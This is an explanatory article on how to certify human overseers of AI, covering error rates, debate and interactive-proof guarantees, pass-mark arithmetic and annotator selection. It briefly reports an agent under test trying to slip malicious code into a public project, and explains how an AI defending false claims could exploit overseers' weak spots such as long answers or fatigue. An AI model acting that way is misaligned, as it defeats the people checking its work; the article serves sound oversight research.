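# How to certify that a human overseer is competent enough for a given oversight protocol

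## What it means to certify a human overseer

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people check what an AI system produces or does, to catch its mistakes before anyone is harmed. This works only if those people are good at checking. Certifying an overseer means establishing through tests that a particular person makes few enough mistakes at a particular kind of check for others to rely on the result.

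A software company might use an AI system to find and repair security flaws in its programs. After working on a program, the system writes a report claiming that no serious flaw remains. A reviewer reads the report, follows the reasoning, looks up what she can in the time she has, and approves or rejects it. The company releases the program only if she approves. These rules form a *protocol*, a fixed procedure that determines what a person sees, what she decides and what follows from her decision. The reviewer is the *overseer*, the person whose judgments the protocol relies on.

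Suppose the company wants to assure its customers that at most a small, stated share of the programs it releases contain a serious flaw. That assurance is a *guarantee*, a statement that the protocol's error stays below a stated level if certain conditions hold. At least one of those conditions concerns how often the reviewer is wrong. Whether a program really has a serious flaw is the *ground truth*. Someone has to establish it independently of the reviewer, because it is used to check her verdicts.

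Other overseers compare outputs from an AI model and say which they prefer. The developer uses their preferences to train the model, so a mistake they keep making ends up in the model's behaviour. Others judge debates, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the judge names the winner. In a simpler arrangement, the overseer questions a single AI adviser before she decides. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of oversight protocols, stresses how hard it is to give useful help to people who already have the output of a system they know to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

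Overseers may also approve actions. For example, a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own, asks its user for permission before running a command. A human refusal can matter a great deal. In July 2026, an agent under test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the margin in several such cases as narrow.

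### Two kinds of error, and whether they repeat

The reviewer can go wrong in two directions.

| | The report is right: no serious flaw remains | The report is wrong: a serious flaw remains |
|---|---|---|
| **She approves** | Correct acceptance: a sound program goes out | *False acceptance*: a flawed program reaches customers |
| **She rejects** | *False rejection*: the company holds back a sound program | Correct rejection: she has caught the flaw |

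An overseer can always lower her false acceptance rate or her false rejection rate by raising the other. If she rejects everything, she will never make a false acceptance, but the company will never release anything. People who measure overseers often measure only one of these rates, which doesn't mean much without the other.

The AI company Anthropic measured false acceptance in a large experiment with its coding agent, Claude Code. Users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but most requests are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't show how often users approve dangerous ones. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%, which puts their false-acceptance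 rate at about 86%. Anthropic gives no false-rejection rate. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the figures in its announcement of an automatic alternative to human approval. The results are good evidence that false acceptance can be very common, but weaker evidence of how common it is among engineers guarding their own systems.

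Errors also differ in whether they repeat. A reviewer makes a *random error* when, for example, she misreads a line and approves a report that she would have rejected on another day. A second opinion helps catch such errors. If three reviewers each misjudge 10% of reports, independently of one another, the majority misjudges only 2.8%. A *systematic error* recurs in the same direction on the same kind of case. If all three reviewers learned from a manual that leaves out one class of flaw, they will approve the same wrong reports, and a majority vote won't correct them. Voting can even increase the error rate. If each reviewer misjudges a certain kind of report 60% of the time, again independently, the majority misjudges it about 65% of the time.

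AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as sources of systematic error. AI assistance adds automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on the law of human oversight, cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Extra reviewers help little if they all share the same bias. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises this problem for AI safety research, and warns that debate and similar protocols may fail because they lack a good method for combining evidence with correlated errors.

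### What a certificate has to contain

A *certificate* is a recorded claim that a named person meets a stated error bound for a stated task. It also has to fix the aids she may use, her working conditions, the confidence behind the claim and the date on which it lapses. For the software reviewer it might read as follows, with figures chosen only for illustration:

> Reviewer A.N. approves at most 10% of wrong reports and rejects at most 10% of right ones when checking this AI system's security reports on payment software, with only the company's code-search tool for help and at most eight reports a day. The confidence level is 95%. This certificate is valid for twelve months, or until the company changes the AI system.

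NASA runs a similar scheme for the people who inspect spacecraft parts for cracks. *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023) describes a strict route on which every inspector must show, with 95% confidence, that they find at least 90% of cracks of a given size. In the common form of the test, the inspector examines 29 cracks of that size, mixed in with uncracked pieces, and must find all 29. An inspector who finds exactly 90% of such cracks in the long run has a chance of 0.9²⁹, about 4.7%, of passing, and a worse inspector has a smaller chance. The 95% confidence therefore means that an inspector below the 90% standard would pass less than one time in twenty. The share of passing inspectors who meet the standard need not be 95%, because it also depends on how many weak candidates took the test.

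The other parts of the certificate matter because error rates change with circumstances. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests, so a bound from a short test would have been far too optimistic for a long shift. Aids can raise or lower the error rate. AISI treats it as an open question whether people with AI assistants tend to ignore the assistance or follow it slavishly, so an overseer's unaided error rate can't be applied to her assisted work until someone has measured how she responds to the assistance. The certificate needs an expiry date because people lose practice, and a new version of the AI system may make mistakes that the old test didn't include.

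Saying "She is an expert" does not certify an overseer, because it identifies a person and perhaps a field but specifies no task or error bound. Expertise in the field also may not be the right skill. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) counts as possible overseers both domain experts, such as doctors or judges, and people who have learned to detect AI failures without any expertise in the task.

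The claim "our raters are 90% accurate on average" is quantitative, but it doesn't establish that a given rater is competent. Half of the raters might score 98% and the other half 82%, and the rater on duty may belong to the weaker half. If 90% of reports are correct, a rater who approves every report without reading it also scores 90%. The raters might also share a blind spot, so that all of their errors come from one class of flaw that they miss every time.

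NASA's history shows the risk of relying on how inspectors perform as a group. For most work, the agency doesn't test inspectors individually. Designers instead assume that a part may contain a crack of a standard size, large enough that most inspectors should find it. NASA's survey of the practice confirms that certified inspectors then need not demonstrate their own detection rate. Parker and colleagues traced some of the standard sizes to a 1973 study with five to seven inspectors per method, and others to undocumented engineering judgment. The 1973 study used 420 cracks but no uncracked panels, so it could not measure the rate of false alarms. The researchers had also etched the panels with chemicals, which left many of the cracks visible to the naked eye, and their analysis grouped together cracks of very different sizes. NASA had believed that 95% of inspectors would meet the 90% detection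 requirement at the standard sizes, but this was wrong for most of them, and the errors were on the unsafe side. Many NASA programmes have used these sizes successfully, which is some reassurance, but their success doesn't show what share of cracks the inspectors missed.

The EU's AI Act requires human overseers of high-risk systems to be competent, but not certified. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* sets out, an overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign the job to competent, trained people with enough authority. The Act sets no numerical threshold for competence, and for one main group of high-risk systems, the start of these duties has moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug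 development, comes closer to what certification needs because it treats human review as a control that itself requires validation, including direct evaluation of its timing, its effectiveness and the ways it fails.

### Where the question came from

One plan for making AI systems do what people want was to ask people many questions and train the systems on their answers. The plan depends on the quality of those answers. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), written when most of the AI safety field was studying machine learning, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that only experiments on people could establish how good the answers are.

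Irving and Askell's main example was debate. A strong judge can follow an argument that she could never have produced, checking that it is consistent and agrees with facts she can look up, so a debate may lead her to answers she couldn't reach alone. But a judge with a strong confirmation bias will favor whichever debater appeals to it, and training on her verdicts will make debaters better at appealing to it. Irving and Askell therefore suspected that there is a threshold of ability below which debate fails. They called this only an intuition, and added that the threshold might vary so widely between questions that even strong judges would fall short of it on many of them. If so, a certificate for "judging debates" in general would be of little use, but one for a defined class of questions could still be sound.

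"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" asks how well people judge without training, whether anyone can distinguish good judges from bad ones, whether the ability carries over from one subject to another, and whether practice or instruction improves it. To identify good judges, it suggests comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, people with more time to think, or known experts. Ideally this filter would need no ground truth, because debate is meant to settle questions that nobody can settle otherwise. But checking that a filter works does require ground truth. Transfer matters because judges must be tested on questions with known answers and then work on questions without them. The paper does not treat subject knowledge as a safe guide to judging ability, citing evidence that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

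Forecasting also gave Irving and Askell reason for hope. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had identified amateur "superforecasters" who for years predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters, and the benefit was still measurable one to two years later. Irving and Askell imagined finding or training "superjudges" in the same way. The analogy is weak in one respect, because forecasters eventually learn the right answer, whereas a judge of hard debates may never learn it.

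Researchers also tried a few informal debates between experts in theoretical computer science, with one side lying. In one, a lay judge sided with the liar. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater failed to notice because the format allowed so little interaction. In a second debate, on another problem, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them picked the honest side. Two anecdotes are weak evidence, but they are a reason to certify people for a particular protocol, since some of what looks like the overseer's error may come from the procedure.

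Irving also co-wrote a broader version of the argument, *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026). It points out that human judgments enter at every stage of training an AI system to behave as people want, from selecting data to supervising the system at work. It identifies five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgment, plural and contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited counterfactual reasoning, and verification limited by the supervisor's expertise. A companion paper, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues), gives examples of the first from decades of psychology: an irrelevant extra option changes which of two others people prefer, and an arbitrary starting number pulls their estimates towards it.

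The software reviewer could run into all of them. Her verdict on a report may depend on the report she read before it. Her colleagues may disagree with her about which flaws count as serious. Reports may arrive faster than she can read them, and some will rest on techniques she has never learned. She may also struggle to work out what would have happened if the AI system had made a different repair. Cases with known answers can expose bias, fatigue and missing expertise. Counterfactual judgments are harder to test because the alternative never took place. Contested values are harder still, because when people disagree about the right answer, there is no error rate to bound until someone writes down the standard that the reviewer must apply. AISI's agenda similarly limits its own problem to outputs whose quality is knowable at least in theory.

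Qualifying an overseer starts with the protocol, because its guarantee determines how many errors she may make, and of which kind. Credentials, training and a qualification test then screen the candidates. Those who remain judge cases with known answers, which gives their error rates, and state their confidence in each judgment, which shows whether they know when they may be wrong. Where no answer key exists, agreement between raters has to be used instead, though it is weaker evidence. The overseer then works through the whole protocol with an AI system more capable than she is, while experts score the outcome, a method called sandwiching. Next, she is tested on the questions an AI system would choose to make her fail. Testing continues once she is at work, because if she falls below the standard, her approvals of reports will look the same as before.

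## Working out how competent the overseer must be

To set a pass mark for the reviewer, the software company has to turn its guarantee about released programs into a limit on her mistakes. Suppose that 10% of the AI system's reports are wrong, and that the reviewer approves 5% of the wrong reports and 90% of the right ones. Of 1,000 reports, she approves 5 of the 100 wrong ones and 810 of the 900 right ones, so about 0.6% of the released programs have a serious flaw. If half of the reports were wrong, the same reviewer would raise that share to about 5%. The company therefore has to decide what share of the AI system's reports might be wrong before it can set the pass mark.

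The running example uses those two rates as its targets, so the reviewer should approve at most 5% of wrong reports and at least 90% of right ones. Both targets apply to a complete review, which consists of several checks. How reliably she must carry out each check depends on how the protocol's guarantee treats human error, and some guarantees don't include it at all.

### When human answers define what is correct

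*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that drafts long legal contracts. The system writes out its whole argument that a contract is right, a rival AI system disputes one step, and a human judges only that step. The paper proves that each debate then needs only a fixed number of human judgments, however long the contract, provided that a person with enough time could have checked the full argument.

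The proof represents human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that returns an answer to any question, and a contract counts as correct if people would judge it correct. By this definition, people can't be wrong about a step, even if they would approve a clause with a loophole in it.

Another version of the theorem allows people to disagree. When the debaters dispute whether a study of caffeine and learning has a clear flaw, one of them might estimate that 75% of people would find one. Human raters then vote, and that debater wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%. The theorem holds only if small shifts in such shares can't add up to a large shift in the final result. An average over many answers meets this condition, but a calculation that depends on whether the number of yes answers is odd or even doesn't, because changing one answer reverses the result. Each dispute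 takes a fixed number of votes. With the constants in the published protocol, that number is about 20 million even when the final result is no more sensitive than the individual answers.

A company could use this theorem to calculate how many human answers it needs, but not how accurate they have to be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is fallible and leave debates with wrong oracle answers as an open problem. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that all earlier theoretical work on debate relies on the same black box, as does their own protocol. This definition is unsuitable for the software reviewer, since attackers can exploit a flaw whether or not she would have approved it.

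### When human error only has to be small

A *safety case* is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, in a data centre with no outside connection. In their argument, debate training keeps the agent's share of wrong answers below a limit, and the data centre's isolation prevents so few wrong answers from causing serious harm.

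Unlike the debate theorems, this argument distinguishes human answers from the truth. It requires human judges whose systematic error relative to the truth is bounded, and an AI model that imitates those judges during training with a bounded systematic error of its own. Buhl and colleagues set random errors aside because these should average out over training. That is reasonable when thousands of judgments shape one model, but not for the software reviewer, because each of her approvals releases a program, and a flawed program does the same damage whether her mistake was random or systematic.

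They suggest testing the judges in trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with the truth. They acknowledge that people who judge well in mathematics may judge badly elsewhere, and that where nobody knows the truth, researchers can look only for biases they have already heard of. They also admit that it is hard to know what level of systematic error is "low enough".

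Buhl and colleagues' safety case lacks a formula that connects the judges' error rate to the agent's. Without one, a company that finds its judges are wrong in 4% of trial debates can't tell whether they have passed. Such a formula might come from another claim in the safety case, that slightly wrong inputs don't change the result of the debate. If someone proved this for errors of up to 3%, 3% would be a candidate for the pass mark. Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence for that claim blank, and they expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument.

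### When human error is a number in the guarantee

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives a formula for a simpler protocol. One AI system defends a fixed claim, and a person questions it and runs a series of checks. She accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it as soon as a check fails or she runs out of rounds before then. In the paper's main example, the system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks individual requirements against the records of speakers and rooms.

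The organiser can carry out a check correctly and still pass a false claim, because the fault is in something she didn't check. The *false-pass bound*, q, is an upper limit on the probability that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, whatever the AI system answers. The design of the task determines q. If the schedule breaks at least one of 100 requirements and she checks one at random, she picks a broken one with probability at least 1/100, so q is 0.99.

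Some tasks allow much stronger checks. Suppose an AI system claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. The reviewer can toss coins to produce a random column t of zeros and ones and compare A(Bt) with Ct, which takes far less arithmetic than repeating the multiplication. If C is wrong anywhere, the comparison exposes the error at least half the time, so q is 1/2.

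A person can also botch a check, for instance by misreading two session times. *Execution reliability*, written c, is the probability that she carries out the prescribed check correctly. Since nobody knows this probability exactly, the calculation uses a lower bound on it. A false claim fails whenever she does the check correctly and the check exposes the fault. This happens with probability at least c(1 − q), so a false claim passes with probability at most

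1 − c(1 − q).

With q = 1/2, a perfect reviewer passes a false claim at most 50% of the time on each check. If c is 0.6, the maximum is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%, which is the true rate when every botched check passes the false claim.

Zhang and colleagues measure the evidence for a claim with a value that starts at 1. Each pass multiplies the value by 1/(1 − c(1 − q)), and a failure sets it to zero. For a false-acceptance target of 5%, the reviewer accepts the claim when the value reaches 1/0.05 = 20.

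The theorem on false acceptance states that the overseer will then accept a false claim with probability at most 5%, whatever strategy the AI system uses. In the proof, each check is like betting the whole evidence value on a pass, at odds that would be fair if false claims passed as often as the bound allows. When the claim is false, the bet is fair at best, so a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever holding 20. The evidence value is not the probability that the claim is true, which would also depend on how often the AI system is wrong.

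A true claim can fail any check, because the reviewer may make a mistake or the AI system may give an inadequate answer. Let a be a lower bound on the probability that an honest AI system answers adequately. If the reviewer requires a claim to pass n checks, then by the theorem on true claims she accepts a true claim with probability at least (a × c)ⁿ. Adding checks makes false acceptance rarer but lowers this guaranteed minimum for true claims.

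Zhang and colleagues prove both theorems, but anyone who applies them has to supply q, a and c. They did not measure c, because no human took part in their simulations, in which one AI model questioned another. Their numerical examples use a formula, meant only as an illustration, in which c rises with effort and expertise and falls with the mental load of the check.

### The reviewer's pass mark

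To use these theorems, the software company first has to narrow the claim. Zhang and colleagues warn that their guarantees may not apply to claims about how a program behaves on every possible input, and "no serious flaw remains" is such a claim. The company therefore has the AI system claim that the program meets every item on a fixed list of security requirements, and the guarantee then covers only that list.

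Suppose the company's check exposes a false claim half the time when the reviewer does it correctly, and the AI system always answers adequately. So q is 1/2 and a is 1, both chosen for easy arithmetic. The required c then depends on how many passes the company asks for.

| Passes required | Lowest c that keeps false acceptance at or below 5% | Lowest c that keeps acceptance of true claims at or above 90% |
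|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 0.974 |
| 5 | 0.901 | 0.979 |
| 6 | 0.786 | 0.983 |
| 9 | 0.566 | 0.988 |

Five passes are enough, but four are too few even for a perfect reviewer, because a false claim would get through with probability 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. To accept true claims at least 90% of the time over five checks, she needs c⁵ to be at least 0.9, so c must be at least 0.9^(1/5), or about 0.979. She can therefore get at most about one check in 48 wrong. With that c, each pass multiplies the evidence value by about 1.96, so the value is about 15 after four passes, below the threshold of 20, and about 29 after five.

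The requirement is 0.979 because we want to release sound programs. Keeping flawed ones out would require only 0.901. A single failed check ends the review, so the reviewer must make no mistakes across five checks to pass a correct report, but has several chances to catch an incorrect one.

The company can use this difference by recording the direction of each slip. By the same arithmetic, the reviewer meets both targets if she passes at most 9.9% of the checks that should fail and fails at most 2.1% of the checks that should pass. Because c combines both directions, a company that measures only c has to apply the stricter limit to every slip.

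Suppose the company believes c is 0.979 when it is really 0.6, and that botched checks always pass. A wrong report then gets through each check with probability 0.7 and through all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%, which is more than three times the target. After five passes, the company would record an evidence value of 28.9, although the value at the true c is only about 6. The review wouldn't reveal the error, because the overseer's approvals of wrong reports look the same as her approvals of right ones.

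If the company discovered the true value and recalculated, it would need nine passes, because 0.7⁸ is 5.8% and 0.7⁹ is 4.0%. This would bring false acceptance back within the limit, but the guaranteed minimum acceptance rate for true claims would fall to 0.6⁹, about 1%. The actual rate depends on how the reviewer's botched checks turn out. A reviewer whose botched checks always pass would approve every correct report, while one whose botched checks always fail would approve only about 1% of them. The company can't rule out the second reviewer if it knows only that c is 0.6.

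The reviewer must be more competent if the AI system sometimes answers inadequately. If it answers adequately 99% of the time, she needs a c of at least 0.989. If it does so only 97% of the time, even a perfect reviewer has a guaranteed acceptance rate of only 0.97⁵, about 86%, so no reviewer can meet the target, however well tested or trained.

### Why an average score is not enough

The theorems hold only if c is a valid bound after every *dialogue history*, meaning any sequence of earlier questions and answers, whatever mistakes the reviewer has already made. The bound must also hold for the particular answer now in front of her. This matters because the AI system writes the answers, and if it is defending a false claim, it can lead her into the situations where she does worst.

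Suppose she carries out every check correctly when the AI system's answer is short, but only 60% of checks when the answer is long and dense. If one answer in twenty on her test is long, she scores 98% and clears the pass mark. An AI system that defends wrong reports with only long answers then faces a reviewer whose c is 0.6, and may get 17% of those reports approved. Zhang and colleagues point out that even an accurate answer can make the check harder to carry out. They conclude that a success rate averaged over participants, rounds or tasks is not evidence for the bound. Fatigue can have a similar effect. Anthropic's testers refused far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on.

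A reviewer's score on one set of questions may reveal little about how it would do on another, as Zhang and colleagues' simulations illustrate with an AI model as the reviewer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 15% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones without revision. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, it accepted wrong answers more often than right ones (32% against 25%). Haiku didn't follow the prescribed checks or the evidence rule, so these results don't test the theorems.

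No test can cover every history, but the company can limit which histories occur. It can fix the format and maximum length of the AI system's answers, cap the number of checks per day, and draw each check at random from a list it completed before the dialogue began. It can then test the reviewer under the worst conditions these rules allow, such as the longest permitted answers at the end of the day, and set c from that score instead of her overall average. Answers that an AI system has chosen to mislead her still need a separate test.

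Some guarantees hold only on average. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, study debates in which one AI system breaks a problem into smaller claims and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. They prove that the honest estimator wins on average over a range of questions, but it may still lose on a small share of them. A company therefore can't apply the guarantee to one particular report, however good the judge is. Li and colleagues offer a guarantee for each question, though they still define the human answers as correct.

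### A better reviewer or better checks

A company whose reviewers fall short of 0.979 can look for better ones. A higher c lowers both error rates, but people who make one slip in 48 may be rare, and confirming that someone is that good takes well over a hundred test cases. The company can instead change the review so that a less reliable person can do it safely. Zhang and colleagues recommend better checks, clearer presentation or better tools rather than a longer dialogue, because a longer review gives true claims more chances to fail and leaves less effort for each check.

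A stronger check allows a shorter review. If a correct check exposed a false claim 85% of the time instead of 50%, two passes would be enough and the required c would fall to 0.949, so the share of checks she may get wrong would more than double. But stronger checks tend to be harder to carry out. In one example, Zhang and colleagues compare a full multiplication of two tables of numbers with five of the random comparisons described above, for the same total effort. They assume values for the mental load of each task and assume that an AI system's answers are adequate 99% of the time.

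| Design | Limit on false acceptance | Guaranteed acceptance of true claims | Meets the 5% and 90% targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five random comparisons | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

The full multiplication would expose every error if the reviewer never made mistakes, but the task is so long that she makes them too often. This result depends on the assumed loads. With half the load, the full multiplication also meets both targets, at 3.4% and 96.6%. A company has to measure how often its own reviewers make mistakes on each kind of check before it can choose between the checks.

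Dividing the work into pieces that are too small also causes problems. If the conference organiser draws one of 100 requirements at random each time and her c is 0.9, she needs 332 passes to reach the 5% target, and she is almost certain to botch at least one check. Zhang and colleagues observe that checking all 100 requirements once would be enough, but that this design needs its own error analysis. In a rough version of that analysis, she accepts a bad schedule only if she botches the check of every broken requirement, so a c of 0.95 is enough for the false-acceptance target. To accept a good schedule 90% of the time, she has to complete 100 checks without wrongly failing a requirement, which takes a c of about 0.999 if she can err in either direction.

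Much of this burden comes from the rule that one failed check ends the review. The software company could instead have a second reviewer repeat every failed check, and reject the report only if both reviewers fail it. If the two reviewers make mistakes independently, then with five passes and a c of 0.95 each, they would approve at most just under 5% of wrong reports and at least almost 99% of right ones. Neither reviewer would qualify alone. The calculation fails if they tend to make the same mistakes.

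Reviewers will also want to pursue whatever looks suspicious, and they can do so without losing the guarantee. Zhang and colleagues let the reviewer mix her own questions with random checks, provided that she fixes the probability of a random check before each round. Her own questions may catch errors, but they don't count toward the guarantee. If she uses the random check half the time, q rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the number of passes rises from five to eleven, and c must be at least 0.990. A reviewer who asks her own questions must therefore be more reliable, unless someone can prove how often those questions expose false claims.

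Theorists of debate have tried to make arguments less fragile. Suppose an AI system argues that most of 99 published papers support some conclusion, and counts exactly 50 in favour. A single miscounted paper would overturn the result, so a checker would have to examine all 50. If the AI system counts two thirds in favour when there is really no majority, at least a quarter of the papers it counts must be wrong, and a small random sample will probably include one of them. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, an AI system loses if its rival can show that its argument is fragile in this way. A human still gives the final verdict on the selected paper, and the proof does not allow for an error in that verdict.

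Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, come closer to allowing for occasional human errors. Their method needs no rival AI system, and it applies to tasks whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. The number of answers that someone must verify is roughly inversely proportional to that fraction. They suggest creating this tolerance through redundancy, by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Since a majority vote doesn't correct shared misconceptions, Buhl and colleagues propose that debaters could block the kinds of claims that humans are likely to get systematically wrong.

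A redesign can also reduce the demands on the overseer by placing more trust in the AI systems. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) include the judge's ability as a variable in their analysis and replace debate with a discussion in which two AI advisers look for the source of their disagreement and may change their minds. In experiments with AI models as judges, the judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% for debate. The judge's ability matters less because she mostly accepts whatever the advisers agree on. If they agree on a wrong answer, she will probably accept that too. The method also assumes that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably, so a company that adopts it needs more evidence about its AI systems, though less about its overseer.

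The right remedy for the software company depends on why its reviewer falls short. If she makes occasional slips, better tools or a second look at failed checks may be cheaper than searching for someone who almost never slips. If she lacks the knowledge to recognise a class of flaw, a colleague with the same training won't help. The company must then find a reviewer who has that knowledge or stop relying on the current reviewer's approval for reports where such flaws may occur.

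## Choosing candidates: credentials, training and qualification tests

To show that a reviewer gets at most one check in 48 wrong, the software company needs well over a hundred cases whose answers it already knows. Such cases are too expensive to use on every applicant. Organisations that hire people to judge AI output therefore start with cheaper filters, such as degrees, interviews, training courses and short qualification tests. These filters are worth having if those who pass them are more likely to pass the expensive test, but they don't certify anyone.

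### Pass marks in practice

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language model of that name, describes in unusual detail how the company selected its annotators. Candidates took four tests. The first was a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and candidates had to score 90% on its opening part. The second had 42 questions. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers about sensitive topics and the ranking of responses, and to write two good responses. In the third, they graded and ranked answers to 31 questions and had to match the preferences of Meta's team on more than 26. The fourth was a writing test. Much of the selection tested writing because Meta also wanted the annotators to write example answers.

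Meta later used a simpler scheme for a harder problem, rating AI answers in 47 language varieties. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 80,000 human ratings. Each expert rater had a 30-minute language interview, attended training sessions, then took a practice test for each of four qualities, such as fluency and tone. The pass mark was 80% agreement with the researchers' own answers, and raters who scored lower had to retrain. Raters from an outside vendor also needed a fluency certificate and had to pass the vendor's quiz first. The practice tests used English examples, even for raters who would judge Bengali or Swahili, so a pass was evidence that a rater understood the guidelines. For evidence of language ability, Meta had to rely on the interview or the certificate.

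In *Eye of Judgement*, Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025) describe POLLUX, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for AI models that write Russian. They formed expert panels by field, including law, science and programming, and selected, trained and tested their members.

Other projects rely on credentials alone. *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) recruited 30 specialists to check how well AI agents had reproduced the code behind published research. Each specialist met at least two of three conditions: a PhD or several publications, two recent first-author papers at leading venues, and experience of reviewing for such venues or a comparable research record. Three specialists examined each paper independently, which helps to catch individual slips. But the recruitment conditions don't measure how often a specialist accepts faulty code.

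Programmes that evaluate the most capable models tend to require candidates to have work experience and pass some kind of test. For *GDPval* (2025), a set of tasks taken from real occupations, OpenAI required at least four years in the occupation, a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Its experts averaged 14 years of experience. *Xpertbench* (2026) required three years of practice, an examination in the field and a trial under the same instructions as the real work. The vendors behind the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used skill assessments, checks of past employers, and interviews conducted by a recruiter or an AI system.

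*D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday moral dilemmas, has some of the highest published pass marks. Candidates needed a master's degree and a score of 85 out of 100 on a closed-book exam. They then judged 50 trial cases and had to reach a Cohen's kappa of about 0.75 against the experts' answers. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. On a yes-or-no task with evenly split answers, a kappa of 0.75 corresponds to 87.5% raw agreement.

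People who rely on others' ratings often can't find out how the raters were trained. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from language-technology papers published from 2018 to 2025. The papers reported the raters' expertise for 86.5% of tasks but their training for only 18.7%. Some of the remaining raters may have had training that went unreported, but readers can't tell whether they were qualified.

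### What a pass shows

These filters measure at least four different things, and a candidate can be strong in one and weak in another.

| Filter | What a pass shows | Why the software reviewer may still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Degree, publications, years of practice | She knew the subject when she earned them | She may skim long reports |
| Quiz on the guidelines | She knows which flaws the company counts as serious | She may not recognise one in a program |
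| Agreement with the test's authors | She judges as they do | She may share their mistakes |
| Checks of attention to detail | She was careful during the test | She may be careless by the end of a long day |

It helps to score these four separately, because each weakness needs a different remedy. A candidate who misunderstood the guidelines needs another hour of training, whereas one who has never learned cryptography needs a narrower task or another job. *ProfBench* (2025) tested its professionals on their field and on their understanding of the task, including attention to detail. A trial under the real instructions, as in *Xpertbench*, covers all four and is more like the actual work. But if someone fails it, the company has to look at the individual answers to find out why.

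A single score can also hide which of the two kinds of error a candidate makes. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of AI tutoring systems, required undergraduates to sort five sound science questions from five faulty ones and get at least eight of the ten right. Someone who recognised every sound question but approved two faulty ones would pass with a false-acceptance rate of 40%. The software company should therefore set a separate pass mark for wrong reports, even in a test this short, though such a test proves little about the candidate's long-run error rate.

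### When the answer key is somebody's opinion

Meta's third test measured agreement with the preferences of its own staff. That makes sense if the job is to apply those preferences, and a developer is entitled to decide what tone its model should take. It is a problem when a question has a right answer and the staff are wrong about it.

Suppose the software company copies the format, with 31 reports and a pass mark of 27, but its test writers have never learned about one class of flaw, so their answer key is wrong on five reports. A perfect reviewer would score 26 and fail, while a candidate who misses only that class of flaw would score 31.

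Selecting by rank makes this worse. For *MSciNLI* (2024), a dataset of relations between sentences in scientific papers, researchers trained seven students and kept the three who agreed most with one of the authors (79.3%, 78.6% and 75.8%). Those three may well have understood the task better, but they could also have shared the author's reading habits, and we can't tell which from the agreement rates. The distinction is even harder to draw with moral dilemmas, as in *D2VBench*, because a candidate who fails may simply hold different values.

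A company that selects this way also loses much of the benefit of a second reviewer, which depends on the two reviewers making mistakes independently. If both were hired for agreeing with the same person, they are likely to repeat that person's mistakes. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement, similarly warns that a homogeneous group of experts may agree closely while amplifying a shared bias.

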